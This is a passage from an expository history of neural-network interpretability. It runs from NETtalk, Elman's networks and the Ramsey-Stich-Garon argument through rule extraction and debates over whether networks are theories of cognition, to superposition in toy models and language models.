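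Cluster analysis did help in comparing networks. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that networks that performed equally well on this task could have similar clusters even when their weights and the responses of single units were completely different. This makes sense, because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the correlation between any two phonemes.

### Whether a network uses what a cluster shows

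Elman's word-prediction network is a cleaner example than NETtalk, because its inputs gave no clue to the categories. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences from a vocabulary of 29 words, joined them into one sequence, and trained a network to predict each next word. The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units. Another 150 units held a copy of the previous hidden activations, so the network could use earlier words in its predictions. Each word had its own input unit, so the input for "man" was no more like the input for "woman" than the input for "break".

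Nobody could predict the next word exactly, but some kinds of word were much more likely than others at each point. Elman averaged the hidden activations for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages. They divided mainly into nouns and verbs, then the verbs divided by whether they took an object and the nouns by whether they were animate. When he replaced "man" throughout with "zog", a word the network had not been trained on, the pattern for "zog" took up much the same position among the other words as the pattern for "man", which could only have resulted from the surrounding words.

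*Connectionism and the Mind* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002) describes Elman's study as one of learning grammatical categories. That summarizes the tree fairly, although "animate" here means only that a word appears in certain positions in his sentences.

Neither study shows by itself that the network used these categories, because cluster analysis does not measure how hidden activations affect the output. If one hidden unit has an activation of 0.9 for every vowel and 0.1 for every consonant, but all its outgoing weights are 0, the hidden patterns may still cluster into vowels and consonants. Yet holding that unit at 0.5 throughout would not change any output.

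Such information can also get into a hidden layer without much learning, because similar inputs tend to produce similar hidden patterns even when the weights are random. Whenever NETtalk pronounced a "t", the same input unit was on in the middle position, so we should expect the hidden patterns for the sounds of "t" to resemble one another. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy would show how much of the tree came from training. To find out whether the network uses a distinction, an investigator has to change the hidden activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. Rosenberg's study of errors came closer to such a test by linking the hidden patterns to behaviour, but shared spellings could have caused both the clusters and the errors.

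### Seventeen propositions in one set of weights

Dyer's graduate would also know many particular facts, and it is not obvious that anyone could find these one at a time. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks contain no separate facts to find. Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs coded a subject, such as dogs, and eight coded a predicate, such as having fur. They trained the network on 16 propositions until its output was above 0.9 for each true one and below 0.1 for each false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was among the 16.

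Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same list with one addition, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and they could find no part of Network B that represented the added proposition. Each answer depended on many weights that also affected many other answers.

This is superposed storage, in which one set of weights holds many learned items and no weight belongs to any one of them. The smallest example has two weights. Suppose an output unit adds up its two weighted inputs and should give 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, −1). The weights (0.5, 0.5) do this. If the second answer should be 1 instead, the weights must become (1, 0), so changing one answer requires changing both weights.

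Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory is like network A, which they did not claim, then beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist. In everyday psychology, we treat beliefs as separate states that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that there is a fact about which beliefs a person used to reach a conclusion. If Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief that the hotel is closed, his belief that the train is out of service, or both. They argued that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition a network like A used.

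The argument threatens a natural way of explaining a trained network, which is to say that it gave an answer because it knew a particular fact. Critics suggested that the pattern of hidden activity could serve as the stored belief. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units had activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas people keep thousands of beliefs while thinking about something else. Other critics proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The Clouseau example requires one belief to be active while another is idle, and Ramsey and colleagues replied that this is impossible for dispositions that all depend on the same weights.

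These replies seem reasonable. More importantly, though, Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden code that stored the propositions separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. The two-weight example has such a code. Changing the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) adds 0.5 to one and subtracts 0.5 from the other, and these changes cancel out for the input (1, 1). No single weight is specific to the second answer, but this combination of changes affects only that answer. Later researchers similarly looked for features in combinations of units.

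The way Ramsey and colleagues coded their propositions creates an even simpler loophole in Network B. The first two predicate inputs are 0 in all 16 of the original propositions, and only "Fish have eggs" turns them on. Backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the sending unit, so the eight weights from these two inputs to the hidden units change only when the network trains on "Fish have eggs". Altering them has no effect on the other 16 answers. Someone could set them so that "Fish have eggs" produces the same hidden activations as "Fish have legs", which the network rejects. Network B would then reject "Fish have eggs" too and answer everything else on the list as before, much as Henry forgot only one thing during his nap.

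The eight weights may not hold the whole added proposition, since training on it changed other weights too. They were also easy to find only because of an accident of the coding, and would have been harder to find if the predicate had shared all its inputs with others. Still, they show that widespread differences between the two networks are weak evidence that no one could isolate a single proposition. If the networks began from different random weights, they would probably have differed almost everywhere even if they had learned identical lists.

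### Bands in the activity of single units

Some hidden units were easier to interpret than this debate might suggest. In *Density Plots of Hidden Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) trained a network on logic problems devised by Bechtel and Abrahamsen. The network had to judge, among other things, whether a short argument was valid. Valid arguments include "If A then B; A; therefore B" and "A or B; not A; therefore B".

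Berkeley and colleagues made a separate plot for each hidden unit, with one dot showing its activation for each problem in the training set. For many units, the dots fell into a few narrow bands with empty space between them. The researchers then listed what the problems in each band had in common. If every problem in one band was built around "or", for instance, and those in another band were not, the researchers could infer something definite about a problem from the unit's activation.

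The type of unit helps to explain why bands appear. Their units did not use the S-shaped function of most networks of the time. They used a bell-shaped one, in which a unit is most active when its total input x is close to a preferred value μ:

y = e^(−π(x − μ)²)

Suppose that μ is 0 and that two features of the problem each add 0.5 to the total. The total can then only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the unit's activation falls into three bands: 1 with neither feature, about 0.46 with exactly one, and about 0.04 with both. A real unit has more inputs, but if training gives lots of them equal or cancelling weights, many problems can still produce the same few totals.

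Berkeley later wrote in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that the analysis had found the network to be sensitive to the main connective of an argument, such as "or" or "if", and that the network had developed rules that were in many cases close to the textbook rules of natural deduction. The sensitivity to connectives is not very surprising because, as Berkeley pointed out, no network could solve these problems without it. The resemblance to textbook rules is more interesting, since nobody had given the network those rules. Truth tables can also determine the validity of arguments like these, without any rules of inference, so Berkeley's speculation that the traditional rules might be the only way to determine validity seems too strong.

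Ramsey and colleagues had limited their argument to networks whose hidden units have no comfortable interpretation. The logic network suggests that researchers need to try interpreting a trained network's units before concluding that it belongs in this group. But the logic problems had a small number of exact features and a known theory behind them, so the researchers knew what to look for in a band. If they had sorted photographs or paragraphs into bands, it would have been much harder to work out what the members of each band had in common.

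### Turning weights into rules

Other researchers wanted a procedure that would automatically describe a trained network as a set of rules. One approach is to extract the rules from the network's weights. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Towell and Shavlik looked for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true", which suit a unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

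Suppose that a unit has a threshold of 6 and the following weights from six inputs, each of which is either 0 or 1:

| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The method first groups similar weights and replaces each with the average of its group, which is 4.0 for A, B and C and 0.3 for the rest. It then removes groups that can never make a difference. Together D, E and F add at most 0.9. One large weight with all three small ones comes to 4.9, which is below the threshold, while two large weights alone come to 8. The small weights are therefore irrelevant, and the rule is:

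The unit is on if at least 2 of {A, B, C} are on.

This rule is exactly right on all 64 inputs for a sharp threshold unit, but only approximate for a smooth one. For example, when A, D, E and F are on, the original weights add up to 5.0, so the smooth unit has an activation of 1/(1 + e¹), or about 0.27, where the rule gives 0. A large enough outgoing weight could make that difference matter, as in Bland's exclusive-or network.

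A single M-of-N rule, such as "at least 5 of these 10 conditions", can replace 252 ordinary if-then rules, one for each combination of five. But the rule is readable only if the conditions have names. Towell and Shavlik built their initial networks from existing rules, so many hidden units already had an intended meaning. In Hinton's family-tree network, someone would have to work out that a unit coded generation before a rule about that unit would make sense.

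They reported that their extracted rules closely matched the networks' accuracy. This is good evidence that the rules are useful, but it does not guarantee that they give the same outputs as the networks, because the two may make different mistakes.

More faithful descriptions are often longer. For example, a threshold unit might have weights of 4.4, 3.6 and 2.9 from inputs A, B and C, and a threshold of 6.8. It comes on when A is on together with B or C. B and C alone add up to only 6.5, which is not enough. We can compare several descriptions of the unit with its behavior on all eight possible inputs.

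| Description of the unit | Inputs on which it matches |
|---|---|
| It is always off | 5 of 8 |
| It is on when A is on | 7 of 8 |
| It is on when at least two of A, B and C are on | 7 of 8 |
| It is on when A is on together with B or C | 8 of 8 |

If we average the three weights, we get the rule about two of A, B and C, which wrongly treats the inputs as equally important. The rule that mentions only A implies that B and C don't matter. Both rules have a fidelity of 7 out of 8, so we can't use fidelity to decide which is closer to the truth. Fidelity also depends on which inputs we test. If A never occurs alone in those inputs, the rule that mentions only A has perfect fidelity.

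### Querying the network from outside

Craven and Shavlik (1996) took the other approach in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, does not use the network's weights. It feeds the network inputs and builds a decision tree that predicts the outputs. Each branching point tests the input, sometimes by checking whether at least M of N conditions hold, and each end point gives an answer.

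Ordinary methods for learning a decision tree run short of data as the tree grows, because fewer training examples reach each new branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy a branch's conditions and labeling them with the network's outputs. These labels include any mistakes the network makes, so the tree is trained to match the network rather than to be correct.

At each stage TREPAN has to decide which end point n to divide further. It picks the one with the highest value of

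reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at an end point of the tree, and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network there. Suppose 30% of inputs reach one end point, where the tree matches the network 80% of the time, and 5% reach another, where it matches half the time. Multiplying reach by the rate of disagreement gives 0.06 and 0.025, so TREPAN extends the tree at the first. A user who wants a shorter tree can stop early and know roughly how much fidelity is lost. Craven and Shavlik reported that the trees stayed comprehensible and had high fidelity on their test problems.

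A black-box method such as TREPAN works on any kind of network, however complicated its weights. But the two exclusive-or networks described earlier produce identical outputs on the four inputs, so TREPAN would have no basis for building different trees for them. Towell and Shavlik's method would correctly describe the first network's OR and AND units as "at least 1 of 2" and "at least 2 of 2".

The length of a faithful set of rules also depends on the task. English has a fairly reliable rule that "c" sounds like "s" before "e", "i" or "y". But Rosenberg noted that NETtalk also learned to pronounce the "f" in "of" as a "v", which happens in no other word. Leaving out this exception would barely reduce accuracy on a dictionary, where "of" appears once, but would reduce it much more on ordinary text, where "of" is very common. He also pointed out that the most common English words tend to be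 the most irregular. DECtalk, a commercial speech system of the time, combined pronunciation rules with a table of common and irregular words that took up about a million bits. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that NETtalk needed only about four bits for each weight, or roughly 75,000 bits in total, though it made more mistakes than a table would. Any rules that matched NETtalk closely on ordinary text would presumably also need a list of exceptions, and shortening that list would make the rules less faithful on some of the most common words in the language.

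## Whether an unexplained network explains anything, 1990 to the present

NETtalk turns spelling into speech, as people do when they read aloud, so a psychologist might hope to learn about human reading from it. In the 1990s psychologists and philosophers argued about whether a network can explain anything about the mind if nobody can explain the network. In this dispute researchers offered the network as an explanation of a human ability, whereas Dyer had earlier wanted an explanation of the network itself.

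### Why a working network is not yet a theory

McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (*Psychological Science*, 1991) that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories.

In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart described what psychologists gain by turning a theory of reading into a computer program. If the program reads, the theory is sufficient for the task, though people may still read in some other way. Writing the program also exposes gaps in the theory, because the programmer has to settle many details that the theorist never considered. Someone who trains a network on spellings and their sounds can skip most of this work. The network may read well, but its success doesn't support any particular account of how reading works, because training it didn't require one.

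Such a network is like a laboratory rat. A physiologist can learn a lot about human kidneys from rats because she can operate on them and measure what happens. But a rat is not a theory of the kidney, so she still has to find out how its kidney works and then check that human kidneys work the same way. A psychologist with a trained network likewise has to find out how the network works and then check that the human mind works the same way.

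The first job may be as hard as studying people directly. This problem is called Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who published a book in 1963 on simulating a firm's decisions. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as puzzling as the system itself.

The paradox seems less serious for networks than it first appears. Investigators can record every unit, change any weight and repeat the training, none of which they can do with a person. A model with many parts may also have a short description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* gives the example of a linear network of 5,000 units, which can have up to 25 million connections. The pattern of its connections confines its activity to six dimensions, so six variables are enough to describe it. Investigators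 can find these variables by recording the network's spontaneous activity. However, units in a linear network just add up their inputs, and networks with thresholds or S-shaped functions may not be as simple.

Green argued in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that the parts of a network correspond to nothing in the ability it models. In Mendel's theory of inheritance, by contrast, each gene is responsible for a trait. Similarly, one symbolic model of grammar had a rule called ATTACH-NOUN, without which it could not attach nouns to noun phrases. But there is probably no particular reason why a network contains unit 123, and the network would probably do about as well without that unit. The success of a network with 326 units also does not confirm that 326 of anything are at work in people, since 325 or 350 units would probably have worked just as well.

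Green imagined a historian who trains a network to simulate political uprisings. The inputs describe the economy, public morale and popular ideas, and the outputs include revolution, reform and defeat by force. The network has 72 hidden units between the inputs and outputs, which the historian calls a distributed representation of the situation. Green thought that even if the simulation worked well, the historian would have learned very little about revolutions unless someone could interpret the hidden units.

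The historian could claim only that some network of this general kind fits the facts. Green thought this too weak to have much scientific value, because so little could refute it. He thought a network could be a serious theory only if its units were treated as literal neurons. But he noted that networks then fit the brain badly, because a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, and few neurons in the mammalian brain do both.

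The example of unit 123 proves less than the example of the historian. The theory of gas pressure explains pressure without giving any individual molecule a special role. Green considered the comparison with atoms and replied that we know what atoms are and could see them if we looked closely enough, whereas nobody knows what the units in a network are meant to be. This is a fair point about whether units exist, but it doesn't show that every part of a good theory needs its own role. The historian has no description at any level of what happens between the inputs and the outputs, and Green accepted that finding one would solve the historian's problem.

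### Principles shared by many networks

In *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, Goldsmith (1998) replied that Green was wrong to look for the theory in a network's units and weights. Scientists use models to develop and test theories, Goldsmith argued, so the terms of a connectionist theory describe how networks behave.

Goldsmith's example was a study of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients make visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot", and errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog". An earlier network had made both kinds of error after researchers damaged it. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice varied the definition of the task, the arrangement of units, the training procedure and the way they evaluated the network. The pattern of errors hardly changed. In every version, familiar word meanings had become stable attractors, which are patterns of activity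 that the network settles into from any similar pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Damage can shift the boundaries between attractors, so that a word settles into the meaning of a neighbouring word.

This answers Green's worry about the 326 units. A theory should leave out details that make no difference when changed, and Plaut and Shallice had evidence about which details those were. They also had a description of what happened between input and output, which the historian lacked. Their network is therefore a good example of one that explains something, though it was no longer unexplained.

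Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, argued more generally that connectionism provides a small set of principles that apply in many domains, and that theories based on them are explanatory as well as descriptive. A descriptive theory summarises experimental results, for example on reading, while an explanatory theory derives those results from principles that researchers have independent reasons to accept, together with facts about the domain, such as how English spelling works. Seidenberg accepted that researchers can also use networks just to implement a theory they already have, or as a kind of statistical tool for analysing complex data. McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, similarly argued that modelling can reveal what general principles imply for experiments.

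Goldsmith reports that one of Seidenberg's examples was a link between two facts about reading, one concerning how common a word is and the other how consistent its spelling is with its sound. The link came from a network that Seidenberg and McClelland had published in 1989. Roughly, the explanation is that training on "hint" or "print" also moves the weights in a direction that helps with "mint". That direction is wrong for "pint", which depends much more on its own training. An irregular word that is also rare gets little of that training, so rarity should harm irregular words more than regular ones. This explanation does not require interpreting any hidden unit.

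Seidenberg also claimed that a single process handles regular words, irregular words and made-up words such as "zint". Coltheart had defended the rival view that people have two routes from print to speech. One route looks up whole words, which we need for "yacht", and the other applies general rules, which we need for "zint". In 1993 Plaut and McClelland reported that a new network could read both irregular and made-up words. It might have developed two routes of its own, with some hidden units dedicated to individual words and the rest to general correspondences between spelling and sound, so they analysed the trained network and found no sign of this.

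Coltheart used this case to distinguish a network's architecture, which its designers choose, from its functional architecture, which develops in training. The diagram of Plaut and McClelland's network showed one route, but one couldn't tell from it how many routes the trained network used. Their result may also have depended on the arbitrary choice of 100 hidden units. The network had to learn about 3,000 words, about 700 of them irregular, so it could not have given each irregular word its own unit. Coltheart suggested that a network with more hidden units might have.

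Seidenberg's reply to McCloskey therefore works well for effects that follow from how networks learn. It works less well for a claim such as "there is only one process", because we can't tell whether that claim is true even of the trained network without looking inside it.

### Training first and finding the theory afterwards

Marr had recommended that researchers work out what a system computes and why before asking how it does so. In 1990, the philosopher Andy Clark suggested that connectionism may reverse this order, with researchers training a network first and looking for the higher-level account afterwards. On this view, an unexplained network is an early stage of research, and the fact that nobody understands it yet is not an objection.

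Coltheart thought the functional architecture had to come first. He doubted that anyone could reliably discover it in a large trained network, and he saw no reason to expect it to match the one people use. As with exclusive-or, training may find different solutions from different starting weights. Designers also tend to start with small weights, which may rule out solutions that require large ones. He described a way to test whether training finds a particular solution:

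1. Choose a task that mixes about 100 irregular words with some regular ones, and give the network more than 100 hidden units.
2. Set the weights by hand so that each irregular word has its own unit and the remaining units handle the general correspondences. Confirm that this network reads all the irregular words and also reads made-up words.
3. Start again from small random weights, train the network many times, and see whether it ever arrives at the solution in step 2.

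In his admittedly very limited experience of such cases, training always led to distributed solutions. If people do keep separate entries for words, networks trained this way would be poor models of them.

Berkeley agreed that matching behaviour is not enough, pointing out that schoolchildren and pocket calculators multiply in different ways. To multiply 13 by 24, the method he attributed to calculators repeatedly halves 13, ignoring remainders, to get 13, 6, 3 and 1. It doubles 24 the same number of times to get 24, 48, 96 and 192, then adds the numbers paired with odd numbers in the first list, so 24 + 96 + 192 = 312. This gives the right answer, but studying it would not show how children multiply.

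But Berkeley thought that the arbitrariness of training could be an advantage. Evolution tends to produce solutions that work without being elegant, such as the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone. Researchers learn to prefer elegant solutions, but backpropagation doesn't select for elegance, so training might produce an untidy solution that a designer would not consider. This is a reason to look at more candidates, but it is weak evidence for any one of them, because there may be many untidy ways to do a task and people may do it differently from the network.

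He also suggested training many networks on a task and seeing which properties of the input they all detect. Psychologists could then test whether people detect the same properties. This partly answers Coltheart, since a property that every network detects doesn't depend on one set of starting weights. But these may just be properties that any solution needs, like the main connective in Berkeley's logic problems. Researchers might have found them by analyzing the task carefully, without training a network.

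### Whether psychology can ignore the network

Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed unexplained networks more easily, by arguing that if a network merely implements a symbolic system, psychologists can describe the symbols and ignore the network. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that psychologists can therefore ignore it.

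One of Chater and Oaksford's arguments concerns speed. Because neurons are slow, some researchers had estimated that any mental process lasting less than a second can have at most about 100 sequential steps. One correct method of addition repeatedly takes 1 from the second number and adds it to the first, until the second is 0. This method needs a million rounds to add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000, but most people can do that sum in less than a second. Facts about the hardware therefore rule out an algorithm that looks fine at the symbolic level. Chater and Oaksford conceded that the true limit might be 10 or 100 times higher, but it would still exclude many algorithms.

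They also discussed an example from Hinton and his colleagues. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you'll probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A symbolic program needs a rule to produce this inference, whereas a network can produce it from the overlap between two patterns. Suppose four input units represent chimpanzees as (1, 1, 1, 0) and gorillas as (1, 1, 0, 1), and an output unit represents liking onions. Training on chimpanzees adds some amount *a* to each weight from an active input. This raises the output unit's total by 3*a* for chimpanzees and 2*a* for gorillas. The network is now more likely to classify gorillas as liking onions, although it had no training on gorillas.

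Chater and Oaksford concluded that we must take seriously the possibility that the cognitive level is not independent of its implementation. This seems reasonable, and it gives psychologists a reason to study networks. But it doesn't help someone whose network remains unexplained, because their arguments depend on features of networks that we do understand, such as overlapping patterns. If anything, it makes the explanation harder to find, since a purely symbolic description might miss part of what the network does.

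### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

Perhaps we should settle for understanding how a network learns, if we understand that better than what it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording proposed understanding a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule, which together are something like a recipe. They conjectured that the rules by which brains develop and learn may likewise be far easier to understand than the resulting properties. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*, a review by a large group that included Kording, describes these three components as the ones that designers of artificial networks specify.

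The onion example shows what a recipe can explain. The learning rule and the two patterns are enough to predict that training on chimpanzees will change the answer for gorillas two-thirds as much as the answer for chimpanzees, whatever the starting weights. But the recipe leaves other questions open, even for a very small network.

Suppose a network's output is the weighted sum of two inputs. The first input is 1 if a photograph contains the shape of a cow, and the second is 1 if it contains grass. In the training set, every cow stands on grass and the other photographs contain neither, so the inputs are either (1, 1), for which the output should be 1, or (0, 0), for which it should be 0. The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to its input. Since the two inputs are always equal, both weights change by the same amount. Training stops when the weights add up to 1, with the difference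 between them unchanged.

Network P starts with weights of 0.4 and −0.4 and ends with 0.9 and 0.1. Network Q starts with −0.4 and 0.4 and ends with 0.1 and 0.9.

| Photograph | Inputs | In training set? | Output of P | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1, 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on a beach | 1, 0 | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Empty field | 0, 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |

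If we count any output above 0.5 as "cow", P detects the cow on the beach, while Q misses it and labels the empty field "cow". The networks have the same architecture, objective, learning rule and training examples.

The recipe does explain why both networks succeed on photographs like those in the training set. We can also use it to work out how to change what they learn. If we add photographs of cows on beaches, with a desired output of 1, both networks will end up with weights of 1 and 0. If we instead shrink the weights slightly after each update, as Hinton did, both weights in each network will gradually move to about 0.5. But we need a particular network's weights, not just the recipe, to find out whether it relies on the cow or the grass, or why it missed the cow on the beach.

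Adding the starting weights to the recipe would be enough in this example, because we can work out the final weights with a little algebra. For a large network we generally have no such shortcut. The starting weights would only tell us which training run to repeat, and repeating it would give us the same trained network, with the same question about it still unanswered.

Larger networks can also change their behaviour on new inputs while the recipe stays the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to do well on examples it has never seen. Copies saved before and after the change share an architecture, an objective and a learning rule, but they generalise very differently. They also differ in how long they trained, so the comparison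 is less clean than the one between P and Q. By several measures, the network usually becomes simpler inside when the change happens, which suggests that the later copy may have a shorter description than the earlier one, though investigators would still have to find it.

Lillicrap and Kording's proposal therefore seems right for questions about kinds of network, such as why networks trained on photographs tend to rely on backgrounds, but it doesn't explain a particular network's decision.

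### Language models as theories of language

The same dispute now concerns language models, which write grammatical sentences although nobody gave them a grammar. In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) responded to a critique of neural networks as models of human vision by arguing that models of language have even deeper problems. Their commentary appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which had published Dyer's 35 years earlier.

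By Coltheart's test of sufficiency, language models show that a network can learn to write grammatical English from examples of text, so any theory that rules this out must be wrong. But these models train on far more text than any child hears, so they don't show that a child could learn the same way from what a child hears. They also don't show which account of grammar is correct, since a model might follow rules much like a linguist's or do something no linguist has described.

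*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* is more hopeful about studying a network's internal mechanisms. It takes grokking as a first indication that training a model to predict the next token can produce higher-level mechanisms, and it notes that researchers can measure and manipulate a language model's internal operations in a way they can't with brains. But it also calls the study of these mechanisms "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them. For now, then, a language model is not so much a theory of language as something that may help researchers develop one, which is how McCloskey viewed networks.

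The psychologist's second job is to check that people work in the same way as the network, and language models make this harder too. If a reading network trained only on correct pronunciations makes the same mistakes as people, that is some evidence that it reads as they do. But people sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are missing", because the nearer noun is plural, and a language model that makes this mistake may have learned it from text that people wrote. Similar errors are therefore weaker evidence of a similar process in a language model, and researchers need to find out what inside the model produces them.

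## Whether networks become harder to interpret as they grow, 2014 to 2026

NETtalk had fewer than 20,000 weights, while current language models have billions. Larger networks seem harder to interpret, but this could mean several things. A larger network has more parts. Each part may also be harder to label with a short phrase that describes what makes it active. And a description of fixed length, such as a page of rules, may capture less of what the network does.

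Only the claim about the number of parts is true by definition, and it doesn't imply the others. Suppose someone replaces every hidden unit with two copies and halves the copies' outgoing weights. The new network has twice as many hidden units but gives the same outputs. Its units are as easy to label as the originals, and any description of the old network's behaviour fits the new one equally well.

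Networks with more parts cost more to study. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, estimated that having people judge each of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition network, would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, judging the 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 would cost about $1.1 million.

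### More features than units

A unit is hard to label if it responds to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one cause of this, superposition, in very small networks. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space. This space has one dimension per unit, so the activations of two units give a point on a plane. A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has units, as overlapping directions. Superposition differs from superposed storage, which concerns weights rather than activations.

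Their network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list of hidden activations h, and reconstructs the original list as x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. The list b holds biases, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Suppose there are three features, two hidden units and no biases. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

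A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is active, with a value of 1, the hidden activations are (1, 0). The readings for the three features are (1, −0.5, −0.5), because A's direction points partly away from the other two. The rectifier turns this into (1, 0, 0), which matches the input exactly. If two features are active, each reduces the other's reading.

| Active features | Hidden activations | Readings for A, B, C | After the rectifier |
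|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With A and B active, the network halves both. With all three active, the directions cancel and the network loses everything.

The rectifier is essential. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues give an approximate loss with two terms. If all features are equally important, it is

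L = Σᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term is the loss from not representing features, and the second is the loss from interference between them. If the network gives A and B perpendicular directions and ignores C, the loss is 1. The triangle represents all three, but each of the six ordered pairs adds 0.25, for a total of 1.5. Shortening the directions can reduce this to 1 but no lower, so the network gains nothing by representing the third feature. A rectifier sets the negative readings to zero, so they add nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active.

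Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features rarely coincide. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network that gives A and B a unit each and always guesses C's average value has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle makes no errors unless features coincide. Its squared error is 0.5 when two features are active, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), and 3 when all three are, which has probability p³, so its expected squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

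If each feature is active 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015, while ignoring C gives an error of about 0.0099, which is 65 times as large. If each is active half the time, the triangle is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25. The errors are equal when each feature is active one third of the time.

Elhage and colleagues saw a similar change in small networks they trained with five features of unequal importance and two hidden units. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger networks have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

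This explains how one unit can respond to unrelated things. In the triangle, the first hidden unit has an activation of −0.5 whether only B or only C is active. If B stood for French text and C for lists of prices, someone who collected inputs with that activation would find both. The two hidden units together distinguish B from C. A unit can also respond to unrelated things without superposition, if the network has enough units for its features but the features' directions don't line up with single units.

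### What superposition predicts about size

Experiments on toy networks by Elhage and colleagues suggest that growth makes a network's units easier to label only once the network begins to run out of useful features. A larger network has room for more separate directions. Of the working definitions of a feature that Elhage and colleagues considered, the one they had in mind while writing was a property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. However, when their toy networks had many more features available than hidden dimensions, doubling the dimensions just doubled the number of features learned, leaving them as crowded as before. Elhage and colleagues think that the number of potentially useful features is enormous.

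*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) examined toy networks with 1,000 features of unequal frequency. The lengths of the feature directions clustered around 1 and 0, so the networks represented most features either almost fully or not at all. They tended to represent the common ones. If language models behave similarly, a larger model would mostly add rarer features, and investigators would have fewer examples of each to work out what it means. The degree of superposition also depended on weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights that Hinton used in his family-tree network, so size is not the only influence.

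Psychologists had earlier argued that adding patterns together can lead a network to learn units that are easy to label. *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks* (Bowers, 2017) describes short-term memory networks that Bowers's group trained to recall either single items or sequences. The networks trained on single items learned distributed representations, spreading each item across many shared units. Recalling sequences required keeping several items active at once, and the networks trained to do this learned units that responded selectively to one item.

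Bowers and his colleagues attributed this to the "superposition catastrophe". Suppose that a network represents four animals by these patterns:

dog = (1, 1, 0, 0), cat = (0, 0, 1, 1), cow = (1, 0, 1, 0), pig = (0, 1, 0, 1)

Adding the vectors for dog and cat gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does adding those for cow and pig. A network that stores two animals as a sum therefore cannot recover which two they were. If each animal has its own unit, every pair has a different sum.

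This account is compatible with the toy models, because both depend on how often things are active together. Elhage and colleagues found that features that tend to occur together usually took perpendicular directions when there was room. But avoiding the catastrophe cannot be the only reason for selective units, since Bowers reports that deep networks also learned them when trained on one item at a time. The type of unit matters too. Bowers notes that Berkeley and colleagues found selective units in networks with bell-shaped activation functions but not in networks with the usual S-shaped ones.

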